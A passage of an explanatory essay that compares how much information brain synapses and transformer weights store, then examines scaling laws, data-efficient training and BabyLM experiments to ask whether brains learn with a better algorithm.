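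Allen-Zhu and Li's results give a rough idea of that number. When they rounded the weights of trained models to 8 bits, which allows 256 values, the models lost no capacity. With 4 bits, or 16 values, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per weight. A weight in these models therefore seems to need between 16 and 256 values. The 26 sizes of a hippocampal synapse fall within that range, so synapses and weights look fairly similar by this measure.

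The networks that used 8-bit weights stored 2 bits in each weight, a quarter of what the format allows. If brains use a similar share of their synapses' capacity, a synapse whose strength can encode 4.7 bits would hold about 1.2 bits of retrievable memory. Nobody has measured this share in a brain, and the brain's learning rule could make it higher or lower.

### The factor of 100 in bits

The ratio of storage is the ratio of connections multiplied by the bits per synapse and divided by the bits per weight. The table gives this ratio for a brain with exactly 100 times as many synapses as the model has weights.

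| Assumption about the synapse | Bits per synapse | Bits per weight | Ratio in bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strengths as in the hippocampus, plus the maximum for wiring | 9.7 | 2 | 490 |
| Any neuron as a target, with 16 bits of strength | 50 | 16 | 310 |
| Strengths as in the hippocampus, no wiring | 4.7 | 3.6 | 130 |
| Strengths as in the dentate gyrus, no wiring | 2 | 3.6 | 56 |
| As in the dentate gyrus, with a quarter retrievable | 0.5 | 3.6 | 14 |

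The top row favors the brain because it compares everything a synapse could hold with what a weight has been shown to hold. The bottom row relies on a guess about retrieval, though it makes no deduction for redundant synapses. The ratios in these two rows differ by a factor of about 35, considerably more than the uncertainty in the synapse count. The middle figure of 130 is close to the original 100, but only because it compares the possible strengths of a synapse with the data retrieved from weights.

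In all five rows the brain has more storage capacity than the model, but it could still hold less information if it uses only a small part of that capacity. Byrnes put an upper limit of 100 billion bits on the brain's learned information, which is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. A trillion-weight model storing 2 bits per weight would hold 20 times that limit.

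## Do transformers store more knowledge per connection than brains?

If a trillion-weight model holds 20 times as much knowledge as a person in a hundredth as many connections, each of its connections stores about 2,000 times as much as a synapse. Hinton's 2023 case for a "much better learning algorithm" rests on a similar comparison, though he didn't calculate the amounts in bits.

### Hinton's argument

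The argument has four steps:

1. A large chatbot has about a trillion connections, and a human brain has about 100 trillion.
2. The chatbot knows far more than any one person.
3. It therefore holds far more knowledge per connection.
4. The likeliest reason is that backpropagation is better than the brain's learning rule at getting knowledge into connections.

Digital Scholarship reproduces an exchange in which the television journalist Scott Pelley asked Hinton whether AI systems are better at learning than the human mind. Hinton thought they might be, because the chatbot's lead in knowledge suggests that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports another interview, in which Hinton said that ChatGPT's technology has 500 billion to a trillion connections and that GPT-4 knows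 "hundreds of times more" than any single human. Taken literally, that is tens of thousands of times more knowledge per connection than in a brain, but "hundreds of times" is only Hinton's impression.

Harms started from the same factor of 100 but counted the extra synapses as a resource. Hinton divides knowledge by the number of connections, so the extra synapses lower the brain's knowledge per connection.

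Hinton went further at a 2023 panel on intelligence research (MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel* transcript). He said digital models are probably just a better form of intelligence, one that could not evolve because it takes so much energy. For 50 years he had thought that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work better, but he no longer really believed that.

Hinton's latest version of the argument, from a February 2026 episode of StarTalk, is milder (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). Asked whether AIs are better at learning than people, he answered that they are "solving a slightly different problem". A person lives for about 2 billion seconds and so has 50,000 connections for every second of life. A language model has far fewer connections and gets thousands of times more experience. Hinton said that backpropagation is very good at packing a lot of knowledge into few connections,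 but people need to get as much as possible out of each experience. He takes this as one reason to think the brain might not use backpropagation. He still believes the first three steps of his argument, but the fourth is now a claim about which learning rule suits which problem.

### How much does a person remember?

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that human memory holds around a billion bits. His estimates combined rates of learning and forgetting with analyses of how much information people need for tasks that rely on memory.

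*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the experiments behind the learning rate. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. They took tests minutes to days later, often with multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. Someone who reliably picks the right picture out of four has retained two bits about it. Other people took the tests without having seen the material, to show how many answers could be guessed. The information retained, divided by the study time, came to about two bits per second, whatever the material.

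A billion bits spread over 100 trillion synapses is 0.00001 bits per synapse, or one bit for every 100,000 synapses.

Byrnes reached a higher figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He guessed that GPT-3 would fit into about 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it holds 100 times as much knowledge as any person about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insects and so on, which gives about one gigabyte for the person. He assigned this knowledge to roughly a tenth of the cortex and multiplied by ten to get 10 gigabytes, or roughly the 100 billion bits of his upper limit. As a check, he noted that someone would accumulate 10 gigabytes by permanently storing 100 bits per second for 25 years. That rate is 50 times the one Landauer found, and it seemed too high to Byrnes, if anything.

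Landauer's estimate can independently support Hinton because it rests on memory tests, but Byrnes's can't, because it assumes that a language model knows 100 times as much as a person.

In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of memory savants such as Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that this much English text would take about three gigabytes with suitable compression, and that the total could be a lot higher because Peek also learned phone books, which are harder to compress. Three gigabytes is 24 times Landauer's total for everything an ordinary adult remembers. If the stories about Peek are even roughly true, Landauer's figure describes what people usually retain and is far below what a brain can hold.

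The table compares these estimates with Allen-Zhu and Li's figures for transformers, which are about 2 bits per weight at best and about 0.05 for facts that appeared only 100 times in mostly junk text. The second case may be closer to how a chatbot learns an obscure fact.

| Estimate for a person | Total bits | Bits per synapse | Model's lead per connection, at 2 bits per weight | Model's lead per connection, at 0.05 bits per weight |
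|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Landauer | 1 billion | 0.00001 | 200,000 times | 5,000 times |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 80 billion | 0.0008 | 2,500 times | 60 times |
| Byrnes, 2024 | 800 billion | 0.008 | 250 times | 6 times |

The model stores more per connection in every case. At 0.05 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model would hold 50 billion bits, less than a person holds by either of Byrnes's figures, so Hinton's second step could be wrong. His third step would still be right, because a model with a hundredth as many connections as a person stores more per connection if it knows more than a hundredth as much.

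### Skills that a chatbot doesn't have

Merkle points out that Landauer's total leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. It may also be unfair to divide a person's knowledge of facts by a synapse count that includes synapses used for movement and perception.

Leaving those synapses out is one way to correct for this. If all of Landauer's billion bits are stored in a tenth of the synapses, the density rises to 0.0001 bits per synapse, which is still only 1/500 of the lower figure for a transformer.

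The other way is to keep all the synapses and add the missing skills to the total. To reach 0.05 bits per synapse, a brain would have to store about 600 gigabytes. Byrnes doubts that skills take up that much space. Engineers have built networks that can recognise speech, produce it, find objects in images or control a robot at least decently, and he believes each would compress to less than a gigabyte. People may well need more information for these skills than such networks do, but closing the gap would take hundreds of times more, and nobody has identified what that extra information would be.

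### Stored information and storage capacity

Even if the brain stores little, it could have room for much more. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* starts from 5 to 10 bits of raw capacity per synapse and divides by ten to allow for redundancy, which leaves about one bit. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses could hold more than 12,000 gigabytes, and Byrnes's higher estimate would fill less than 1% of that capacity.

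Byrnes admitted in 2024 that he had been sloppy about the distinction between capacity and stored information. He gives the example of a language model with 100 billion random weights that trains on a single token, which has enormous capacity but almost no useful information. Landauer made the same distinction in the title of a follow-up paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

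A learner may need more capacity than its final knowledge takes up, because the extra lets it consider several guesses at once. Suppose a small child hears the word "dog" as a brown spaniel runs past. The word could mean dogs, spaniels, brown things or things that run. A learner with little capacity has to settle on one guess early, but with more it can keep track of all four until later examples rule out three. Byrnes thinks the cortex may do this on a huge scale, with most of its capacity holding faint degrees of belief in ideas that turn out to be false. This would explain why developers get better results from training a large model and compressing it than from training a small one, since most of the faint beliefs are noise once training is over and can be thrown away.

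Landauer similarly speculated in 1986 that people retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively because their brains have much more capacity than they need for storage.

Spare connections might also save computation. In a discussion under Byrnes's post, the writer Jacob Cannell argued that the brain's language areas run a larger, sparser version of what a language model does. A compact network uses all its weights for every query, while a larger one can use only the relevant part. Byrnes doubted that the brain saves computation this way. He estimated that a tenth of the cortex performs 3 trillion operations in the 0.3 seconds he allowed for a thought, ten times what GPT-3 needs for a comparable step. Cannell estimated that the two need roughly the same amount. Neither estimate shows a clear saving in computation that would explain the brain's extra synapses.

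Cannell also suggested an economic reason for the different designs. AI developers have plenty of text but little memory on the chip, so they benefit from training a small network for a long time. Animals need fairly few resources to maintain synapses, but they gain experience slowly. If he is right, transformers store more knowledge per connection because that makes good use of developers' resources, and the brain's lower storage per connection need not reflect a worse learning rule.

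### Could any learning rule fill a brain?

A person has 50,000 synapses for every second of life, so reaching even 0.05 bits per synapse would require storing 2,500 bits every second. That is more than 1,000 times the rate Landauer measured. At Byrnes's generous 100 bits per second, a 2-billion-second life would yield 0.002 bits per synapse. Unless the learning rule can store thousands of bits per second, a big brain and a short life will produce a low figure, so a low figure is weak evidence about the quality of the rule.

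Hinton's best reply is that the senses supply far more than people keep. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, the light-sensitive cones of one eye produce about 1.6 billion bits per second, while people process only about 10 bits per second in activities such as reading, typing and memorising digits. The paper puts the upper limit of the brain's capacity at 5 × 10¹⁴ bits (10¹⁴ synapses times 5 bits each), which one eye produces in less than four days. Peek also seems to have kept far more from his books than other readers do. So the brain doesn't store most of the data it receives, even though it has room for more.

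But much of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment earlier, and most of the rest isn't worth keeping. What is worth keeping depends on the training signal. Training penalises a language model whenever it fails to predict the next digit of a phone number in its training text, so backpropagation pushes it to memorise the number if it can. A person who looks up the same number loses almost nothing by forgetting it. If a brain trained to predict text still stored very little, that would be better evidence of a poor learning rule.

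Backpropagation looks less impressive when judged by how much experience it needs instead of how much knowledge it stores per connection. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per weight, while a person can often remember a fact after hearing it once.

In 2023 Hinton argued that such comparisons had been unfair to machines because they set an MIT undergraduate, with years of learning behind her, against a network that started from nothing. He told the MIT CBMM panel that the gap is much smaller when a large language model gets a few examples of a new task. This is a good point about the value of earlier learning, but the model learns from the examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, so its success doesn't show that backpropagation can store a new fact quickly.

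### Knowing facts and working things out

Hinton's second step compares one person with a system that has read the work of millions. That reading gives a chatbot broad knowledge, but not necessarily deep knowledge. According to another transcript from The Singju Post, Hinton told the comedian Jon Stewart that a friend who knows a lot about a subject is probably a bit better at it than the model.

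Working out something new is a different ability from storing knowledge. On the MIT CBMM panel, Pietro Perona, who works on computer vision at Caltech, described software that recognises about 100,000 species of plants and animals, more than any naturalist can. Yet in 2023, he said, no machine came close to even "a lousy biologist" at planning an experiment and interpreting the results. Byrnes likewise thinks the human advantage lies in figuring out how to do unfamiliar tasks. He attributes this to differences in how people learn from rewards and in their inductive biases, the conclusions they lean towards before seeing the data. He doesn't think it comes from a larger store of information.

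The strongest argument against separating knowledge from the ability to figure things out is that this ability also depends on learning. A person who has solved many kinds of problem remembers general strategies as well as facts, and a memory test might not measure those strategies. Byrnes accepts that this explains part of the human advantage but thinks it doesn't explain most of it, and says he won't try to prove that. The contrast has also weakened since 2023, because developers now train models to reason in words before they answer, as Hinton described on StarTalk.

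Hinton's example of the board game Go shows that a program can get far better at a task without storing much more information about the world. Early programs imitated the moves of human experts and could never get much better than them. Later ones played against themselves and became far stronger than any person. The rules of Go fit on a page, and these games add almost no information about the world beyond those rules. Hinton says in The Singju Post's transcript that he expects language models to improve in a similar way, by reasoning from what they already believe and correcting contradictions. A model that did this could become much more capable while storing about the same number of facts.

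## What would a hundred times more parameters do for a transformer?

Developers have trained transformers of many sizes on many amounts of text, so we can estimate what extra weights would do for one. The estimates come from scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. The best-known formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and unlimited text, because nobody can be sure which word will follow "Anna bought a". The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink.

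Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this formula in 2022 after training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the runs by reading the positions and colours of dots on a published chart, and the original fit did not match them. The DeepMind group's software had stopped before it reached the best fit, and rounding had made the published constants worse. The corrected formula is

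L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

It implies that a developer with a fixed amount of computation should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the DeepMind group's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that advice robust.

### The effect on loss

For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the size term and the data term are both about 0.032, and the predicted loss is 1.88. With 100 times more parameters, the size term shrinks about fivefold (100^0.3478 ≈ 5), and the loss falls to 1.86. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would reach only 1.85.

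The table also includes a model trained on a billion tokens, roughly as much language as a person takes in while growing up.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 0.032 | 0.032 | 1.88 |
| 100 trillion | 15 trillion | 0.007 | 0.032 | 1.86 |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 0.032 | 1.064 | 2.91 |
| 100 trillion | 1 billion | 0.007 | 1.064 | 2.89 |
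| 70 million | 500 billion | 0.901 | 0.110 | 2.83 |

With a billion training tokens, nearly all the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of text, and adding weights can't reduce that part of the loss. The formula predicts that a transformer as large as a brain, trained on a billion tokens, would do slightly worse than a model with 70 million parameters trained on 500 billion tokens.

Larger networks learn more from each example. According to the formula, a model with 100 trillion parameters would need about 2.9 trillion tokens to reach a loss of 1.88, which the trillion-parameter model reaches with 15 trillion. A hundredfold increase in size therefore cuts the data needed by about a factor of five. The larger model would still need roughly 3,000 times more language than a person takes in. If brains followed this formula, their size would explain very little of their ability.

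A small fall in loss can still matter. The drop from 1.88 to 1.86 is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. If the entire improvement fell on one token in a hundred, the model would give those tokens about 13 times as much probability as before. The formula doesn't predict which tokens would improve, but a model that improved this much on the results of calculations, or on the decisive step of a proof, could be far more useful.

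### Beyond the original experiments

A model with 100 trillion parameters is about 6,000 times larger than any that Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit their formula. *Skaling* (2026) tested how well such formulas predict runs outside the range used to fit them. Across several comparisons, the DeepMind formula's error was three to seven times larger far outside that range than within it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions.

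The faulty constants predict almost the same small gain as the corrected ones. A bigger problem for the prediction is how little text the model would have for its size. With a billion tokens, a brain-sized model would have 0.00001 tokens per parameter. The five recovered runs with the fewest tokens per parameter all had fewer than 0.4, and some of them had losses up to 70% higher than other models that used similar computation. Besiroglu and colleagues left these five out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. Including them raises the prediction for the brain-sized model from 2.89 to 2.97, but makes the data term so uncertain that the standard error of B is five times B.

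The formula may have the wrong form. It adds the size term to the data term, so extra weights lower the loss by the same amount however little text there is. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that when models train repeatedly on a small dataset, a formula in which the effect of size depends on the amount of data fits substantially better. With ordinary training, making a model too big for its data can even raise its loss, so 2.89 may be optimistic.

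### Are brains too big for a lifetime of data?

At 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 100 trillion parameters should train on 2,000 trillion tokens. Someone who takes in a billion tokens every 20 years would need 40 million years to take in that many. The researcher Carl Shulman made this point on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that the DeepMind result would suggest "many millions of years of education" for a brain of human size.

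Shulman argues that evolution couldn't provide training this long because animals die. Doubling the length of a training run roughly doubles its cost, but an animal's chance of living to use what it learns falls exponentially with the length of its childhood. If 2% of the young die each year, about 67% survive a childhood of 20 years and 45% survive one of 40 years, but only about two in a billion would survive one of 1,000 years. Shulman concludes that animals are badly undertrained for the size of their brains. He also thinks that brains perform well despite this because they are more efficient than current models.

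His argument explains why childhood isn't longer, but not why the brain isn't smaller. By the same formula, a brain with a trillion connections would do almost as well on a billion tokens as one with 100 trillion, and need far less food. Either the extra synapses do something that the formula leaves out, or the formula doesn't apply to brains.

Steven Byrnes takes the second view. In a June 2023 note added to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he sees "a kernel of truth" in Shulman's argument but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He argues that the cortex learns so differently from a transformer that there is little reason to expect the formula to hold even approximately. He also points out that people's skills often stop improving with practice, which is odd if they are millions of years short of training, though he admits that other changes with age make this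 evidence less clear. Finally, he says the brain's memory capacity is too small for the argument to work, but this objection is weaker now because a year later he accepted that a brain's capacity could be much greater than the amount of information it stores.

Another objection is that we don't know how to convert a brain's synapses and sensory input into the parameters and tokens the formula uses. A participant in the online discussion *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big* asks how many tokens a second of sight is worth, and why it shouldn't be twice or half as many. The participant doubts that anyone can convert either synapses or sight to within a factor of ten.

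The two objections remove a reason for thinking that the brain is too big, but they don't show that brains use their synapses well. They also leave open what a learner with so little data could gain from so many connections.

### Gwern's hypothesis

Extra parameters might make learning more efficient. Byrnes quotes a reader, AI_WAIFU, who suggested that brains hold 100 to 1,000 times less information than language models but have far more connections than they need to store it. The surplus would let brains learn more from their data and cope with neurons that are noisy and sometimes die.

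Gwern develops this idea into a theory of how human learning differs from that of a transformer. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce prediction error, so a network settles on the nearest set of weights that predicts its training text well. Those weights usually encode a mixture of memorised passages and shortcuts that fail on unusual cases. A more general method may exist, but to reach it the network would have to pass through a long series of settings that predict the text no better, or even worse.

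A network with far more weights than it needs has many more routes between arrangements of them. Large training steps can then move it out of the first arrangement and eventually to the general method, which Gwern calls catapulting. Exact memories don't survive this well because they depend on precise weights, which keep changing. The result would be a learner that generalises well but remembers few details, which is roughly how people differ from chatbots.

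Part of the support comes from double descent, a pattern in which a model's error on new examples first falls as the model grows, then rises, then falls again. Suppose we fit a curve to ten noisy measurements. A curve with three adjustable numbers captures the trend. One with ten can pass through every point, but usually only by swinging wildly between them. One with 1,000 can pass through the points in countless ways, and a fitting procedure that keeps the adjustable numbers small can find a smooth one. Networks can show the same pattern with longer training or more data.

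Gwern also relies on grokking, the late switch from memorised answers to a general method in small networks. The switch is more likely with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · ∂L/∂w

The constant λ sets the strength of the shrinking. Memorising many separate examples takes large weights, so weight decay makes memorisation hard to maintain. A general method needs less information and works over a wider range of weights, so a network that finds one tends to keep it. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, which means anything that discourages a model from fitting accidental details of its training data.

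Gwern thinks the hypothesis could explain several odd facts about people. Childhood amnesia would be a side effect of weights that changed a lot during early learning. The spurts and setbacks of child development resemble training runs in which the step size repeatedly rises and falls, and the loss jumps each time the steps get larger, then drops to a new low. Sleep might shrink all the synapses together, much as weight decay shrinks a network's weights. The memory savant Kim Peek, who could not explain many common proverbs, would be someone whose brain stayed closer to memorisation.

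But Gwern designed the hypothesis to fit these facts, so they can't also be used to test it, and each has other possible explanations. Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis. Gwern himself notes that in spaced repetition experiments, people who memorise better also tend to understand better.

Under this hypothesis, the extra factor of 100 would help a network resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for most people to notice that still make the network give the wrong answer. Gwern cites a mathematical result from 2021 suggesting that image classifiers have at least 100 times too few parameters to resist them. By analogy, he guesses that a model like GPT-3 might need 100 trillion parameters to be as hard to fool as a person. He thinks the training method would have to change as well. He rates the whole proposal "unlikely".

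### How to test it

The full test would train a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words. Gwern would make the text as varied as possible, remove duplicates, and train on it several times with a step size that repeatedly rises and falls. The network should look like a failure for much of the run, then improve at many tasks at almost the same time.

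The cost in computation is less forbidding than the size suggests. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and 100 million words are around 130 million tokens. One pass with 100 trillion weights would therefore take

6 × 10¹⁴ × 1.3 × 10⁸ ≈ 8 × 10²² operations

or about a thousandth of what a trillion-parameter model needs for 15 trillion tokens. The weights alone would occupy 200 terabytes at 16 bits each, however, and nobody knows which settings would make the method work.

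Gwern therefore suggests starting with arithmetic. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, train models of several sizes both in the ordinary way and by catapulting, and compare how quickly errors on those problems fall as the models grow. The catapulted models might be worse at first, but they should improve faster. Researchers could then look inside them to see whether they had learned a real method of calculation.

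He also proposes training a small image classifier this way and checking whether it resists adversarial examples. Most theories of adversarial examples don't predict that an unusual training schedule would help a small model, so a large improvement would be strong evidence for his theory.

### Experiments with little data

Researchers have since tested part of the idea, because they expect new text to run short before computing power does. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computation.

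With standard methods, extra size soon stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the group tuned the number of passes through the text and the step size for each. The largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. At the peak step size of 0.001, that halves an unused weight in about 220 steps, compared with about 7,000 at the usual setting.

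After this change, larger models always did better. With N in billions of parameters, the loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Increasing a transformer's parameters a hundredfold, from 1 billion to 100 billion, would lower its loss from 3.48 to 3.43. Any increase beyond that would barely lower it further.

The group gained more from ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. The models differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training text. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. This may be because a model tends to rely on one of several useful clues, and separately trained models rely on different ones.

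With many large models in the ensemble, the estimated limit was a loss of 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the standard method. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. This figure is an extrapolation to an infinite number of infinitely large models, but even to match the best ensemble the group trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, the standard method would need 3.75 times as much text. On three science and common-sense benchmarks, the best ensemble beat the best standard model by 9% on average. The saving in text stayed roughly constant in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

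These results support Gwern's claim that very large networks can learn well from little text if something keeps them from memorising it, and he cites the paper as consistent with his view. But the improvement was smooth, with no sudden switch to a general method. Double descent didn't appear either, as theory predicts when regularisation is well tuned. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had seven parameters per token, while a brain has about 100,000 synapses for each token of language, so these experiments are far from the conditions Gwern has in mind.

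Kim and colleagues also found that much of the gain didn't require a large final model. They generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a single model, one-eighth the ensemble's size, on a mixture of that text and the original text. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that a learner needs spare capacity mainly while it is learning. But a model trained on text from another model of its own size also improved, reaching the estimated limit for a single model of any size. So a better training procedure could replace extra parameters for at least part of the gain.

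Later work confirms that regularisation helps when text is scarce. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compared weight decays of 0.1 and 1.0. The stronger decay was worse when models saw each token once, but it reached a lower loss with repeated data and enough computation. Xu and colleagues hid random tokens from the model during part of its training, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

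The largest claimed reduction in training data on a small dataset comes from Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an open benchmark that fixes the data at 100 million tokens and sets no limit on computation. In March 2026, Q Labs reported that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, matched what a standard model would achieve with a billion tokens. That tenfold reduction is well short of what people seem to achieve. If the same factor held for the brain-sized transformer with a billion tokens, its predicted loss would fall from 2.89 to 2.28, still far above 1.88.

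Ensembling's advantage over a single larger model may come from the shortage of data. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) cites a proof that, with unlimited data and under certain conditions, widening a single model helps at least as much as adding more models. It is also hard to say what the brain's extra synapses do, because 100 trillion synapses could act like one enormous network or like many smaller ones whose outputs are combined.

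The experiment closest to catapulting is *q0* (2026), which trains for hundreds of passes through a fixed dataset in short cycles. Each cycle produces a slightly different model, and the method combines the models' predictions. Gwern expects a single network to reach a better arrangement by the end of such a process, whereas *q0* gains from keeping many of the networks along the way. Gwern also suggests checking how much each model adds to an ensemble, because models that have moved far apart should make different mistakes.

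Time could become a constraint before computation does. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which covers models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, found that the best possible result can require too many sequential training steps to be practical. More chips can speed up each step, but they can't start a step until the previous one has finished. Gwern expects catapulting to have the same problem, and thinks it would favour chips that complete each step quickly over larger clusters.

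## Do people learn from less data, and why?

More parameters and better training might cut the text a transformer needs by a factor of five or ten. The gap between the amount of language a person hears and the amount of text a model trains on is thousands of times larger than that. This gap is the strongest evidence that the brain has a better algorithm, but word counts can mislead as easily as synapse counts.

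### How much language a person hears

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that models get four or five orders of magnitude more language than children do. The code for his chart of the gap, *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"*, assumes people hear between 100,000 and a million words a month. The upper estimate also includes 250,000 words of reading a week after age five. This gives a total of 24 million to 435 million words by age 20.

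*What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* estimates that a child hears 42 million words between the ages of one and five, assuming 3,600 words an hour for eight hours a day. This separate estimate falls within Frank's range for young children.

Developers now train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*. The table uses a lower figure of 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words.

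| Learner | Words | How many times more text the model gets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Child of five, Frank's bounds | 6–60 million | 190,000–1.9 million |
| Adult of 20, Frank's bounds | 24–435 million | 26,000–470,000 |

A billion tokens, the allowance for a human childhood in the scaling-law estimates, is therefore generous.

These ratios compare how much text each learner gets, not how much it needs. A model trained on 11 trillion words can write computer programs and translate between dozens of languages, and no five-year-old can do either. To compare the algorithms, we have to know how much text a transformer needs to match a child at a task the child can do.

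### Training models on a child's supply of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well language models learn from limited text. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply a mixture of speech to children, other conversation, children's stories, film subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles, but entrants may use other text. In 2024, the models that made more passes through their text did better. The organisers have since capped most entries at about ten passes because, as Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, no child hears everything dozens or hundreds of times.

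The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The violins are cracked" and "The violins is cracked". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared results from several years. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people agree with the expected answers about 90% of the time.

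On this test, the gap in data looks surprisingly small. GPT-BERT scored five points higher with ten times more text, and if its score kept rising at that rate for each tenfold increase, it would reach 90% with about 600 million words. Children have adult-like syntax by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. The gap would then be a factor of 12 instead of 100,000 or more. Charpentier and colleagues also report that some BabyLM entries do about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which was trained on vastly more text, so most of a large model's training text evidently does little for this kind of grammar.

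The factor of 12 probably makes the models look more data-efficient than they are. GPT-BERT trained on its text several times, and only about a tenth of that text was speech to children. A third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of articles and stories written by a larger language model, so GPT-BERT benefited indirectly from that model's much larger training set.

Scores on other grammar tests are lower, and more text doesn't always help. To turn "The girl who can swim is singing" into a question, English speakers move the "is" of the main clause: "Is the girl who can swim singing?" A learner who moved the first helping verb instead would get "Can the girl who swim is singing?" Both rules give the same result for short sentences, which make up most of what children hear, yet children settle on the right rule. Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, barely beat chance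 on questions like these, and that increasing its training text from 10 to 50 million words didn't help. According to *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, even the best early BabyLM entries failed at basic questions that children can handle by age two.

The models can still learn some difficult grammar. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) tested models from the 2024 competition and found that they could distinguish grammatical constructions that look identical.

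The models' knowledge of the world lags further behind. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared, the best 2026 entry trained on 100 million words had scored 59.5% on EWoK, a test that asks which of two situations is more plausible, where chance is 50%. The models are also much worse than children at following the unwritten rules of conversation, such as staying relevant and saying neither too much nor too little. Progress among the best models has also been slow. In 2025, no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the organisers' versions of GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner.

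### Is the speech that children hear better for learning?

Parents talk to children in short sentences about things in view, which may teach more per word than the text in a typical training set. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of home recordings from 20 English-speaking families, made from the child's point of view. GPT-2 models trained on one family's speech averaged 55% on a simple grammar test, and a model trained on all 2.8 million tokens from the 20 families scored 67%. The model trained on all the families scored 50% on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge, which is no better than guessing, even though every item used only words from the transcripts.

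Training on real speech gave the models no special advantage. Their scores for word meaning and world knowledge rose faster with added text when the group trained them on simple conversations written by GPT-4 than when it used the real recordings. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 did equally well on BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words of conversation with children and on the same amount of Wikipedia. BabyLM entrants have also tried presenting simple sentences before complex ones, without consistent gains.

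A follow-up suggests that much of what a transformer learns from so few words is vocabulary specific to the home the words came from. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained a separate set of models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. Each set predicted new speech from its own home better than speech from the others. Words missing from the training text made up about 6% of the test but accounted for 95% of this advantage. A much simpler program that counts sequences of up to five words produced nearly the same pattern of similar and dissimilar homes. Mixing speech from more homes improved prediction but had no clear effect on grammar.

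Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models must differ in their computations, because the kind of text that suits children makes so little difference to the models. That seems too strong, because the transcripts leave out what the child was looking at, who was speaking and what happened next. The speech might be most useful when combined with this information, and a transformer that had both might benefit too.

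### Learners with equal experience

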